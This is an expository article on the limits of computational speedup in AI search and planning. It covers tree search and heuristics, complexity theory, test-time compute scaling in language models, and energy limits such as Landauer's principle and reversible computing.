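# Physical limits on computational speedup in AI search and planning

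## Search, planning and the meaning of a speedup

A search program looks for a series of choices that leads to a goal, such as the moves that win a chess game, the steps of a proof, or the characters of a lost password. Planning is search in which the choices are actions. The number of possible series usually grows exponentially with their length, so a slightly longer plan can take many times as long to find. Using faster computers, or more of them, helps, but their operations take time and energy, their parts sit some distance apart, and their memory takes up room. How much faster a search can run therefore depends on physics as well as mathematics.

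### States, actions and trees

Suppose a driver wants to reach a hotel in an unfamiliar town. The *state* is the junction where the car stands and the direction it faces. The *actions* are turning left, going straight on and turning right, each of which changes the state. The *goal* is to be at the hotel. *Searching for Solutions*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, reduces such problems to finding a path from a start to a goal through a network of states. The computer does this before the car moves, which works only if its description of the town is good enough. The textbook requires a state to contain all the information needed to predict what an action will do and to determine whether the state satisfies the goal. If roadworks have closed a street and the map doesn't show the closure, the route may fail however quickly the computer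 found it.

The possible routes form a tree. Three roads lead away from the first junction, and each ends at a junction with three more, so there are 3 partial routes after one step, 9 after two, 27 after three and 81 after four. Each point in the tree is a *node*. The number of options at each step is the *branching factor*, written b, and the number of steps the search looks ahead is the *depth*, written d. The last level of the tree holds b^d nodes, which in this case is 3^4 = 81. The whole tree holds 121, but the last level's share grows with the branching factor, so b^d is a fair estimate of the total when b is large. In chess, where a player has about 35 legal moves on average, looking four moves ahead (two by each side) produces about 1.5 million nodes.

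Breadth-first search is an exhaustive search that tries every option, level by level. *Uninformed Search*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Minnesota, gives both its running time and its memory use as on the order of b^d, where b is the number of branches at each node and d is the depth. In the slides' example, b is 10, and the search processes a million nodes a second and stores a kilobyte per node. A search to depth 6 then takes one second and a gigabyte of memory, while a search to depth 12 takes nearly 12 days and a million gigabytes.

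Programs rarely search this way when there is an alternative. A *heuristic* is a rule or a learned estimate that tells the search which options to try first or to skip. The driver could use the straight-line distance to the hotel, trying the roads that reduce it first and leaving the others for later. If this removes one road in three at every junction, 16 of the 81 routes remain. But the only bridge across the river may lie at the end of a road that first leads away from the hotel, so a program that skips options permanently can miss the best route, or every route.

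Planning programs usually work from a more compact description than a street map. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of STRIPS, a planning language from 1971. A state assigns true or false to each of n facts, such as "the door is locked" or "the robot holds the key". An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in the goal state, with each action's preconditions met when its turn comes. Since n facts allow 2^n combinations, a description with 80 facts, which fits on a page or two, defines about 10^24 states.

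### Speedup, latency and throughput

*Speedup* is the time a task takes on a reference machine or method divided by the time it takes on the new one. If a search took ten hours and now takes two, the speedup is 5. The figure depends on what one counts as the task. *Latency* is the time until one result is ready, and *throughput* is the number of results finished per unit of time. A machine, or a collection of machines, can greatly improve one without changing the other.

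If a chess program plays against itself and spends exactly one second on each move, in a calculation that can't be divided, an 80-move game takes 80 seconds and one machine finishes 45 games an hour. A thousand machines, each playing its own game, finish 45,000 games an hour. This thousandfold increase in throughput helps someone who wants a large collection of games, but it doesn't shorten the wait for any one game. Each game still takes 80 seconds, because a second machine can't start on the fortieth move until the first has chosen the thirty-ninth and produced the new position.

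Computer scientists describe the difference with two quantities. The *work* of a computation is its total number of steps. Its *span* is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. One chess game in the example has a work and a span of 80 moves. The thousand games together have a work of 80,000 moves, but their span is still 80.

Gunther (2011), in *A Note on Parallel Algorithmic Speedup Bounds*, works through a program of 18 tasks, each lasting one unit of time, whose longest chain has nine tasks. One processor needs 18 units. No number of processors can finish in fewer than nine, so the speedup can never exceed 2. (Amdahl's law, which counts only the share of the work that must run alone, gives a looser ceiling of 4.5 for the same program.)

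In general, a computation with work W and span S takes at least W/P on P processors, because the processors can at best share the work evenly, and it also takes at least S. *Lecture 2 Notes* (Westrick, 2025) gives an upper bound of W/P + S for any scheduler that never leaves a processor idle while a task is ready. With such a scheduler, three processors would complete Gunther's 18 tasks in 9 to 15 units. The ratio W/S, which Westrick calls the parallelism of a computation, is the largest speedup that extra processors can give. It is 1 for a single chess game and 100 for the hundred independent operations in Princeton University's *parallel sequences*.

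These bounds leave out the time data takes to travel between processors, so a real machine does worse.

### Where speed comes from, and what holds it back

A program can run sooner because the machine has faster parts or more of them, or because a better method needs fewer steps. Faster parts are the most convenient, since they shorten every step, even when each step depends on the one before, without anyone having to rewrite the program. But they have become hard to get. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, recounts that Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because its power density required awkward cooling. Manufacturers kept clock rates between 1 and 6 GHz and instead put several processor cores on a chip, but extra cores do not speed up a chain of dependent steps.

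Reducing the number of steps in a search can help more than running each step faster. Edelkamp and colleagues, for example, asked how long the shortest plan can get when every action has one precondition and one effect. With six facts there are only 64 states but 120 possible actions, which makes 2^120 possible sets of actions. Checking those sets one by one, at a billion a second, would take some 10^19 years. They instead used a SAT solver, a program that finds true-or-false values to satisfy a list of logical conditions and rules out large groups of cases at once. It found the answer, 39 actions, in about two weeks on one processor core. With seven facts, the team found a shortest plan of 50 actions but could not prove that 50 is the maximum.

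Markov's review sorts the limits on computation by whether they concern engineering, design effort, energy, space or the complexity of the problem. For search, three broader categories are enough. Mathematical limits concern how many steps a problem needs on any machine. Physical limits concern the least energy, time and space a step can take under the laws of nature. Engineering limits concern how much of each a step takes on machines that people can build now.

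It is easy to mistake an engineering limit for a physical one. By the time of Markov's review, for example, chipmakers were printing 14-nanometre features with 193-nanometre light, although diffraction had seemed to rule out even 65-nanometre features at that wavelength. They did this by distorting the printing masks so that the blurred image came out right. It is also a mistake to assume that every true physical limit constrains computers today. Markov judges several of the best-known ones too loose to matter for practical computers, and finds the limits that come from space and communication much tighter. It is therefore useful to ask how far present machines are from any given limit.

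### How the number of steps grows

The mathematical limits depend on how fast the number of steps a method takes grows with the size of the problem, n. A method takes *polynomial* time if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n^3. It takes *exponential* time if the number grows like 2^n or 10^n. Doubling n multiplies n^3 by eight, while adding 1 to n doubles 2^n. At n = 80, a method that takes n^3 steps needs 512,000, and one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^24.

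P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) gives jigsaw puzzles and sudoku as examples of NP problems. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, so their solutions are easy to check but hard to find, but nobody has proved this. Some problems first placed in NP have later been shown to be in P. Testing whether a number is prime had been known to be in NP since the 1970s, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur proved that it is also in P.

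PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, since a program can try one candidate after another and reuse the same memory. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE can be converted to it in polynomial time. Part of the difficulty is that the shortest plan may be exponentially long, which makes it impractical even to write down.

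The mathematical limits are in one respect less secure than the physical ones, because these separations are conjectures. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. This is the assumption that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying lists of conditions with at most three variables each, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Enter.co, in *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, reported that the new method would be faster than exponential but slower than polynomial, so the question of P and NP stays open. A proof-checking program had accepted the argument, but a group of specialists that includes two originators of the hypothesis had yet to examine it. Anthropic separately claimed the same result within hours. According to Tamindir, in *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi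 Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Anthropic's paper states that the result has no consequences for solving such formulas in practice. If the proofs stand, the conclusions of many theorems that assume the hypothesis will lose their support, but no working search program will get faster.

Complexity classes describe only how hard it is to solve very large problems exactly in the worst case. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) notes that practical planners succeed in many domains despite Bylander's theorem, and credits Bylander with the explanation that they exploit the special features of each domain.

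The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies to the writer Ramez Naam, who had argued that AI cannot improve itself explosively because interesting problems get harder much faster than computers get better. One of its examples is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. Every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case, but researchers have solved an instance with 85,900 cities exactly and have come within 0.05% of the best tour for one with 1.9 million. The essay also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that if P and NP differ, the limit might plausibly apply to human brains too, and that a machine would need only better heuristics than ours to outdo us.

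This seems right as a reply to the general argument, but it is weaker for problems with no structure that a heuristic can exploit. An encryption key with one wrong digit won't decrypt the message, whereas a tour 0.05% longer than the shortest one is still good.

### A search of 10^24 nodes

The limits are easier to compare when they are all applied to one search. Suppose the search is exhaustive, with a branching factor of 10 and a depth of 24, which gives 10^24 nodes. Suppose also that a processor handles one node per nanosecond, a billionth of a second. This is generous, because a modern processor completes only a few clock cycles in that time.

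One processor then needs 10^15 seconds, or about 32 million years. A billion processors that share the work perfectly need 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. Making the parts ten times faster would cut either time by 90%, or allow the search to go one level deeper in the same time. In such searches, the depth reached typically grows with the logarithm of speed.

A better method saves more time. If a heuristic could safely reduce the ten options at each step to three, the tree would shrink to 3^24, or about 280 billion nodes, and the single processor would finish in under five minutes. If the goal state is known and the actions also work in reverse, the program can search from both ends and meet in the middle. It then visits about 2 × 10^12 nodes in roughly half an hour, if it has enough memory to store one of the two halves. The exhaustive figure applies to problems with no structure to exploit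 and is a baseline for comparison on other problems.

The span of this search, its longest chain of dependent steps, is only about a hundred steps. A node at depth 24 depends only on the 24 choices above it, and picking the best of 10^24 results takes about 80 rounds of pairwise comparison. With a processor for every node and no delay between them, the search would end in a tenth of a microsecond. The mathematics of work and span allows this, but 10^24 processors would need power, give off heat, require memory for their results, and fill a volume that signals take time to cross. Later sections examine the energy, distance and memory involved in the same search.

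## What a faster computer buys in search and planning

An exhaustive search to depth d examines about b^d nodes, where b is the branching factor. A computer that is S times faster examines S × b^d nodes in the same time, so it reaches a new depth d′ where b^d′ = S × b^d, which gives d′ = d + log S / log b. The speedup therefore adds log S / log b levels, regardless of the original depth.

With b = 10, as in the search of 10^24 nodes, a computer a million times faster can search six levels deeper in the same time, reaching depth 30 instead of 24. In chess, where b is about 35, the same speedup adds fewer than four levels, or not quite two moves by each side. For the driver with three roads at every junction, it adds between 12 and 13 levels. Depth therefore grows only linearly when speed grows exponentially. If processors doubled in speed every two years, the search with ten options would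 gain one level about every six and a half years.

A few more levels may still matter a great deal. If the shortest plan has 26 steps, a search to depth 24 finds no plan, but a hundredfold speedup lets the search go deep enough to find one.

### Searching for programs

A search can also look for a computer program, choosing it one bit at a time. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so the branching factor is 2. A speedup of S therefore adds log2 S bits to the longest program an exhaustive search can reach. A millionfold speedup adds about 20 bits, or two and a half characters of text at 8 bits each.

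Some candidate programs run for a very long time or never stop, so the search can't run each one to the end. Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, gives every program a probability in advance, usually a lower one for longer programs. It sets a total time T, runs each program for no longer than its probability times T, and doubles T if none of them has solved the problem. Making a solution one bit longer typically halves its probability, so it takes about twice as long to find.

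Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* extends this method to a series of tasks. The system, OOPS, keeps its earlier solutions, and a new program can call them or use them to make certain instructions more probable. In an experiment with 73 possible instructions, OOPS first learned to produce a string of ones followed by equally many twos. It then searched for a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, and found one that was ten instructions long. Schmidhuber estimates that the earlier solution in effect supplied ten bits of the new one, which made the search about 1,000 times faster and cut it from years to days. He also calculates that OOPS would have solved the ten-disk puzzle in less than an hour, with no easier tasks beforehand, if it had been given only the seven instructions that the core of the solution needs.

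Schmidhuber also asked what hardware alone could achieve. He puts the limit at about 10^51 operations per second for each kilogram of matter, so a machine with the mass of the sun could perform about 10^83 operations in a minute. There are about 1.6 × 10^60 programs of 200 bits, and running each for 10^20 steps takes about 10^80 operations, which fits within the minute. Running every program of 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text, for the same number of steps would take the machine more than 10^21 years. Adding matter wouldn't solve the problem, because the machine can't gather it faster than light travels. But these lengths count only the bits that earlier solutions don't supply, so a system with a good stock of components can write much longer programs.

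### Fewer steps instead of faster ones

A chess program has to allow for an opponent. It scores the positions at the last level of its search and works back to the current one. A position where the program moves next gets the score of its best option, and a position where the opponent moves next gets the score of the option worst for the program, since the opponent will presumably choose that one.

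Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer as a full search while examining fewer positions. Suppose the program can play A or B, and the opponent has three replies to each. The program examines A first and finds that the replies lead to scores of 5, 7 and 8, so A is worth 5. The first reply it examines to B leads to a score of 2, so B is worth at most 2 and the program will play A. It can skip the other two replies to B and, in a deeper search, everything that would have followed from them. The method is named after two numbers it tracks during the search. Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold it to. The program stops examining a position as soon as that position's value can no longer fall between them.

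The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it examines the reply that scores 2 last, it has no replies left to skip. In the best case, it always examines the strongest move first. To show that the chosen move is worth at least 5, it then has to examine only one of its own moves at each turn but every reply by the opponent, so only every other level multiplies the number of positions by b. To show that no move is worth more than 5, it has to examine all of its own moves but only one reply to each. Each of these proofs takes about b^(d/2) positions.

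If the tree of 10^24 nodes belongs to a game, alpha-beta pruning could solve it by examining about 2 × 10^12 positions in the best case, which would take one processor roughly half an hour. With the moves in random order, it would have to examine closer to b^(3d/4), or 10^18, positions, which would take some 30 years. In the best case, alpha-beta doubles the depth a program can search in a given time. Going from 24 levels to 48 with faster hardware alone would require a speedup of 10^24.

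Such savings can be described by the *effective branching factor*, the number that, raised to the power d, gives the nodes actually examined. At best, alpha-beta pruning lowers it from b to the square root of b, which is from 10 to 3.2, or from 35 to about 6 in chess. Cutting ten options to three leaves 3^24 of the 10^24 nodes, a saving of a factor of 3.5 × 10^12. It also makes faster hardware more useful, because a given speedup adds more depth when b is smaller. A millionfold speedup adds 12 or 13 levels with three options, compared with six with ten. However, a heuristic that discards options may discard the right one, which alpha-beta pruning does not do.

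### How accurate a heuristic has to be

A* search uses a heuristic without this risk. For every state it reaches, it adds the number of steps taken so far to an estimate of the number remaining, and it always continues from the state with the lowest sum. If the estimate is never too high, the first plan that A* completes is a shortest one. To guarantee this, A* must examine every state whose sum is below the length of the shortest plan, because any of them might have led to a shorter one.

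The number of states A* examines depends on the error in the estimate. Suppose the shortest plan has d steps, every action can be undone, and each wrong turning leads into a separate branch with no other way out. After k steps down a wrong turning at the start, the goal is d + k steps away. With a perfect estimate, the sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining is d + 2k, which is more than d, so A* never enters the branch. If the estimate is always half the true distance, the sum is k + (d + k)/2, which stays below d until k reaches d/3. For a plan of 24 steps with ten options at each, A* then follows wrong turnings for up to about eight levels and examines on the order of 10^8 states. That is far fewer than 10^24, but the number still grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and a plan of 48 steps takes about 10^16.

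If the estimate is instead never more than four steps too low, however long the plan, A* abandons each wrong turn after about two steps, so the number of states it searches grows only in proportion to d. *Predicting the Performance of IDA∗ using Conditional Distributions* (2014) credits work by Pohl and Gaschnig in the 1970s with showing that the search grows exponentially when the error is a fixed proportion of the distance, and linearly when the error stays below a fixed number of steps.

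That accuracy is hard to achieve, and in planning it often isn't enough. In *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, Helmert and Röger (2007) studied a hypothetical heuristic that equals the true distance minus a small constant. In Gripper, one of their test problems, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With 16 balls, the shortest plan has 47 steps. If the estimate is one step too low, A* must examine at least 5,046,269 states, about half of all those the robot can reach. If it is three steps too low, A* must examine nearly all of them and does no better than breadth-first search. The robot can carry the balls in any order, so almost every state lies on or very close to a shortest plan. Pohl's result doesn't apply here because it assumes that only one route leads to each state.

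A better estimate would hardly help here unless it were perfect. Helmert and Röger suggest improving other parts of the method, for example by treating interchangeable objects as the same. If only the number of balls in each place matters, the 16-ball problem shrinks from ten million states to about a hundred. Another option is to stop requiring the shortest plan. At the time of their paper, two leading optimal planners could solve no more than 8 of the 20 standard Gripper tasks, while planners that accept any valid plan solved all 20 in a few milliseconds.

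No such shortcut exists for every problem, unless some widely held conjectures are false. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves that planning is PSPACE-complete in general and works out which restrictions on the actions make it tractable. Edelkamp and colleagues point out that the hardness result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. If the limit is one of each, the problem is still NP-hard, and its exact difficulty is an open question.

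Planners can succeed despite this theorem when problems have special features, such as interchangeable objects, parts that don't affect one another and mistakes that can be undone. Helmert and Röger note that many standard test domains are provably easy if any plan will do and hard only if the plan must be the shortest. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that solvers can handle planning problems with millions of variables and conditions once they are translated into lists of logical conditions. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, grants that heuristics often work on problems that are intractable in the worst case, but argues that the quality of heuristics is also limited and that some problems will be hard to solve even approximately.

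### Measured returns in games and other tasks

Games provide the longest record of how more computing power has improved performance in practice. Players' strength is usually measured in Elo points, a scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared past performance with the computing power used in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. A player with a 242-point lead can expect to win about 80% of the available points in a match. In all five fields, steady progress had required exponential growth in computing power.

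The formula for depth suggests why this should be so in games. Each tenfold increase adds the same number of levels, and each level seems to add roughly the same amount of strength. But programs improved over the same decades as computers, so a historical record doesn't cleanly separate their effects. The post *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, on the forum LessWrong, tried to separate them by running versions of the chess program Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. Over those eight years, a good home computer became about eight times faster. The old version needed about 32 times the computing power to play as well as the new one. With eight times as much, it closed between 30% and 50% of the gap, depending on the measure used, so better software accounted for at least half of the progress.

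In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a system that learns by playing against itself and uses a neural network to guide a search through future moves. They played Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, and Jones varied the board size and the amount of training. Ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points, and a player with twice the compute of its opponent won about two thirds of the games. Larger boards needed more compute for the same standard of play, but the gain per tenfold increase stayed the same. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar behaviour in Connect Four and Pentago.

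Jones also varied how much the trained players searched before each move. As search increased, strength rose along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. In this case at least, ten times as much training shifted the whole curve, so that a player needed about a fifteenth as much search to reach the same strength.

Whether these returns count as logarithmic depends partly on the unit. Elo is a logarithmic scale of the odds of winning, so a gain of 500 points for ten times the compute multiplies those odds by about 18. Strength in Hex therefore grew slightly faster than compute when measured in odds.

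### Language models and test-time compute

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a reasoning model writes a long chain of them before giving its final answer. It can use more test-time compute on a question by writing a longer chain or making more attempts. Evaluators usually measure test-time compute in tokens.

Suppose a problem takes d consecutive steps, a model gets each step right with probability q, and something can check the final answer. One attempt succeeds with probability q^d, so the model needs (1/q)^d attempts on average, as if it were searching a tree with branching factor 1/q. Over 24 steps, a model that guesses among ten options needs 10^24 attempts, one that is right a third of the time needs 2.8 × 10^11, and one that is right nine times in ten needs about a dozen. As in the earlier result about depth, the gain from more attempts is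 logarithmic: making S times as many lengthens the problems the model can solve by log S / log(1/q) steps. A million attempts are enough for about 130 steps if the model is right 90% of the time, and for nearly 1,400 if it is right 99% of the time.

This is only a rough picture, because real models sometimes notice and repair their mistakes and also tend to repeat them. It does resemble the results in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), where success fell exponentially as problems got larger, and the problem size at which it fell off grew as a power of the model's parameter count.

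The chance of solving a problem at least once follows another S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts. The middle of the curve is fairly straight, so growth can look logarithmic there, but it isn't logarithmic overall. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, a 63% chance in a hundred and near certainty in a thousand. For a whole benchmark, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reports that log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^b often fits well, where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Both a and b are negative, so the curve flattens as it nears 100%.

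In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured such curves over unusually large ranges. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than evaluators normally allow. Each model could submit up to 999 answers to a task, and the task counted as solved if any answer was correct. The table gives the mean gain over the usual budget. Its last column divides this gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, because the ranges differ so much.

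| Benchmark | Increase in tokens | Mean gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
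| HealthBench (clinical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is mostly due to the narrow range, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and has an uncertainty of ±11.0 points. So a logarithm describes some of these curves adequately over one or two tenfold increases, but the slope differs about a hundredfold across benchmarks.

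The model's ability explains some of the variation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) finds that extra compute helps most when a model can reach correct solutions but doesn't yet do so routinely. Models too weak for a task mostly repeat their failures, and very strong models have little left to gain. This fits the FrontierMath results of McFadyen and colleagues, in which the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. The newer models gained mainly by solving harder tasks and by solving them more reliably, while savings in tokens were less consistent.

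Making a single chain of reasoning longer can even reduce accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then declined. On olympiad programming problems, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) found that Qwen3-235B stopped improving at about 48,000 tokens, while two gpt-oss models kept improving up to their limits. The gpt-oss models did worse than Qwen3-235B on short budgets and better on long ones.

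Extra attempts help most when there is a way to pick out the good ones. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, resubmitting answers to Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when it wasn't. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which asks AI agents to organise scattered information, has no such check. Combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra changed the score by half a point or less, at three times the cost. Using the reference answer to choose the best of the three would have added 4.5 points. An exhaustive search for a key or a proof has a built-in check, but a model drafting a business plan does not.

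For problems that models do solve, the computation needed grows much more slowly than b^d. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that tasks which take people ten times as long require about 15 times as many reasoning tokens. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* also finds that the length of correct solutions grows as a power of problem size. These figures exclude failed attempts. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved 83.8% of the easiest logic puzzles and 5.7% of the hardest. The tested models used 4,000 to 11,000 tokens per puzzle on the easiest and 20,000 to 61,000 on the hardest.

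## Energy and the physical ceiling on operations and storage

A program that examines 10^24 nodes discards intermediate results at nearly every one, and thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of energy for discarding information. Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a computation can run on a given amount of energy and how much information fits in a given space. Experiments have confirmed the thermodynamic limit, but physicists still disagree about what the quantum limit on speed implies for computers.

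### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release heat when it erases a bit. His argument uses entropy, which is k_B ln W for a system with W equally likely states, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has two such states, so its entropy is k_B ln 2. Erasing the cell sets it to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero. Total entropy cannot fall under the second law of thermodynamics, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k_B ln 2. For surroundings at temperature T, this means absorbing at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, which is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature.

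Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* derives the same result from the laws of motion, which never take two different states of an isolated system to the same later state. The information about whether a cell held 0 or 1 therefore has to survive somewhere. If the computer doesn't keep that information in another bit, the information ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

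The limit therefore applies to losing information, not to calculation itself. NOT swaps 0 and 1, so its input can always be worked out from its output, and it doesn't have to dissipate any minimum amount of energy. AND gives 0 for three of the four possible pairs of inputs, so it loses information. According to Lloyd, John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate k_B T ln 2 of energy, which turned out to be false.

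No one tested the principle directly for half a century. Bérut and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, used a single microscopic particle as a one-bit memory. The particle could rest in either of two neighbouring wells of potential energy, which represented 0 and 1. The team erased the bit by changing the wells so that the particle always ended in the same one. As they slowed the erasure, the average heat released fell towards the Landauer limit and levelled off there. A conference talk from the same month, *Experimental confirmation of Landauer's principle*, also claimed the first confirmation. The experiment used a feedback loop to create virtual wells for a charged particle in water.

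Landauer's limit, a minimum of k_B T ln 2 of heat per erased bit, holds only on average. Dillenschneider and Lutz (2008) calculated in *Memory erasure in small systems* that a single erasure can release less heat than this, because heat fluctuates at small scales. Over the vast number of erasures in a large search, the fluctuations average out.

### What the search would cost

Suppose the search of 10^24 nodes erases 1,000 bits per node as the program overwrites old positions, scores and counters. The true number depends on the program. The search would then erase 10^27 bits in total, releasing 2.9 million joules, or 0.8 kilowatt-hours, at the Landauer limit. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost 8 cents. A billion processors sharing the work over 12 days would together draw about 3 watts.

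*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that switching one logic gate in CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, takes 10^-16 to 10^-13 joules, or 35,000 to 35 million times the Landauer limit. *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time computing* (Konopik, Korten and colleagues, 2021) cites a measurement of 4.5 × 10^-10 joules per 32-bit operation, or 1.4 × 10^-11 joules per bit, for the Xeon Phi, an older 60-core Intel processor.

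| Basis | Joules per bit | Energy for 10^27 bits | Average power over 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit at 300 K | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 0.8 kWh | 3 W |
| One gate switch in current chips | 10^-16 to 10^-13 | 28,000 to 28 million kWh | 100 kW to 100 MW |
| Arithmetic on the Xeon Phi | 1.4 × 10^-11 | 3.9 billion kWh | 14 GW |

The middle row is too favourable to the chips because it counts one gate switch per erased bit, while a processor switches many gates for each bit of a result. Ho and colleagues calculate that NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip widely used for AI, has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, though only some of them serve that operation. Dividing the H100's rated power by its peak speed gives about 7 × 10^-13 joules per 16-bit operation, hundreds of times less than a 32-bit operation took on the Xeon Phi. This figure is calculated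 from specifications rather than measured, and it leaves out most of the energy used to move data. Fetching one bit from external memory takes about seven times as much energy as a 16-bit operation.

### Computing without erasing

Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can avoid erasing anything. It first runs the program forwards and records whatever each step would otherwise have destroyed. It then copies the answer into blank memory. Finally, it runs the program backwards, which uses up the record step by step until the working memory is blank again and only the input and the answer remain. Erasing the record instead would release the heat that the method is supposed to avoid.

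Running the program forwards and then backwards takes about twice as many steps, and the record grows with the length of the program. Bennett later found a way to use less memory by taking more time. To advance by two segments, the computer runs the first segment and saves its state as a checkpoint, runs the second segment from there, and then reverses the first to clear the checkpoint, which makes three runs instead of two. If the computer splits each segment in half in the same way, through ten levels, a program of 1,024 steps takes 3^10 = 59,049 steps, about 58 times as many. But the computer holds at most about 11 checkpoints at once, compared with 1,024 entries in the full record.

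An exhaustive search can use the simpler version if the program numbers its candidates and tests them in order. The program runs a test, records the candidate if it passes, and then reverses the test to clear the memory the test used. It moves to the next candidate by adding 1 to a counter, and it can undo that step by subtracting 1. The search takes about twice as many steps, and each processor needs a record of only one test at a time. A heuristic search usually has more to undo because it keeps changing its list of promising states.

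Saving energy this way also requires circuits that recover the energy they use. Lloyd describes a gate that draws energy from a store such as a battery and returns it after the operation. He reported in 2000 that engineers had built reversible electronic circuits that dissipated considerably less energy than conventional ones. Commercial processors still work irreversibly. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible designs from their estimates because they would require substantial changes to the hardware, including careful matching of signal delays.

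Copying an answer without heat also requires blank memory, which takes energy to produce. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) ask how many bits about its environment a learning system can acquire for each joule of heat it releases. If the system reuses its memory and its entropy is the same at the end of each cycle as at the start, the Landauer limit applies, which at 300 kelvin allows at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule.

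Suppose a system receives a blank register from outside, and the energy used to blank it isn't counted. The system can make a perfect copy of the environment's bits by flipping each blank bit whose counterpart in the environment is 1. Every flip is reversible, so the copying can dissipate as little heat as one likes if it goes slowly enough. The system can gain information with so little dissipation only because the energy for blanking the register is left out, and including it restores the limit. By the same reasoning, a reversible search machine saves energy only if it clears its memory by running backwards. If it takes fresh memory for every node and leaves it full, erasing that memory later will use energy.

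### Why real costs are higher

Completing an operation in finite time also takes energy beyond the Landauer limit. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2013), in *Detailed Jarzynski Equality applied to a Logically Irreversible Procedure*, found that the work of erasing a bit came close to the limit only when the erasure was very slow. In a formula given by Konopik and colleagues, an operation that takes time τ needs at least k_B T ln 2 + a/τ of energy, where a is a constant that depends on the device. Both theory and experiments support this form for operations not too far from thermal equilibrium. Halving τ doubles the extra heat per operation and, because the device then performs twice as many operations per second, quadruples the extra power.

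Their main result compares two ideal computers that must complete N operations in the same fixed time. The serial computer performs one operation at a time, so each must be faster as N grows, and the energy per operation rises in proportion to N. The parallel computer adds processors in proportion to N, so the time and energy per operation stay the same. Ignoring the Landauer term, the size of problem a serial computer can solve grows with the square root of the available energy, while for a parallel computer it grows in direct proportion.

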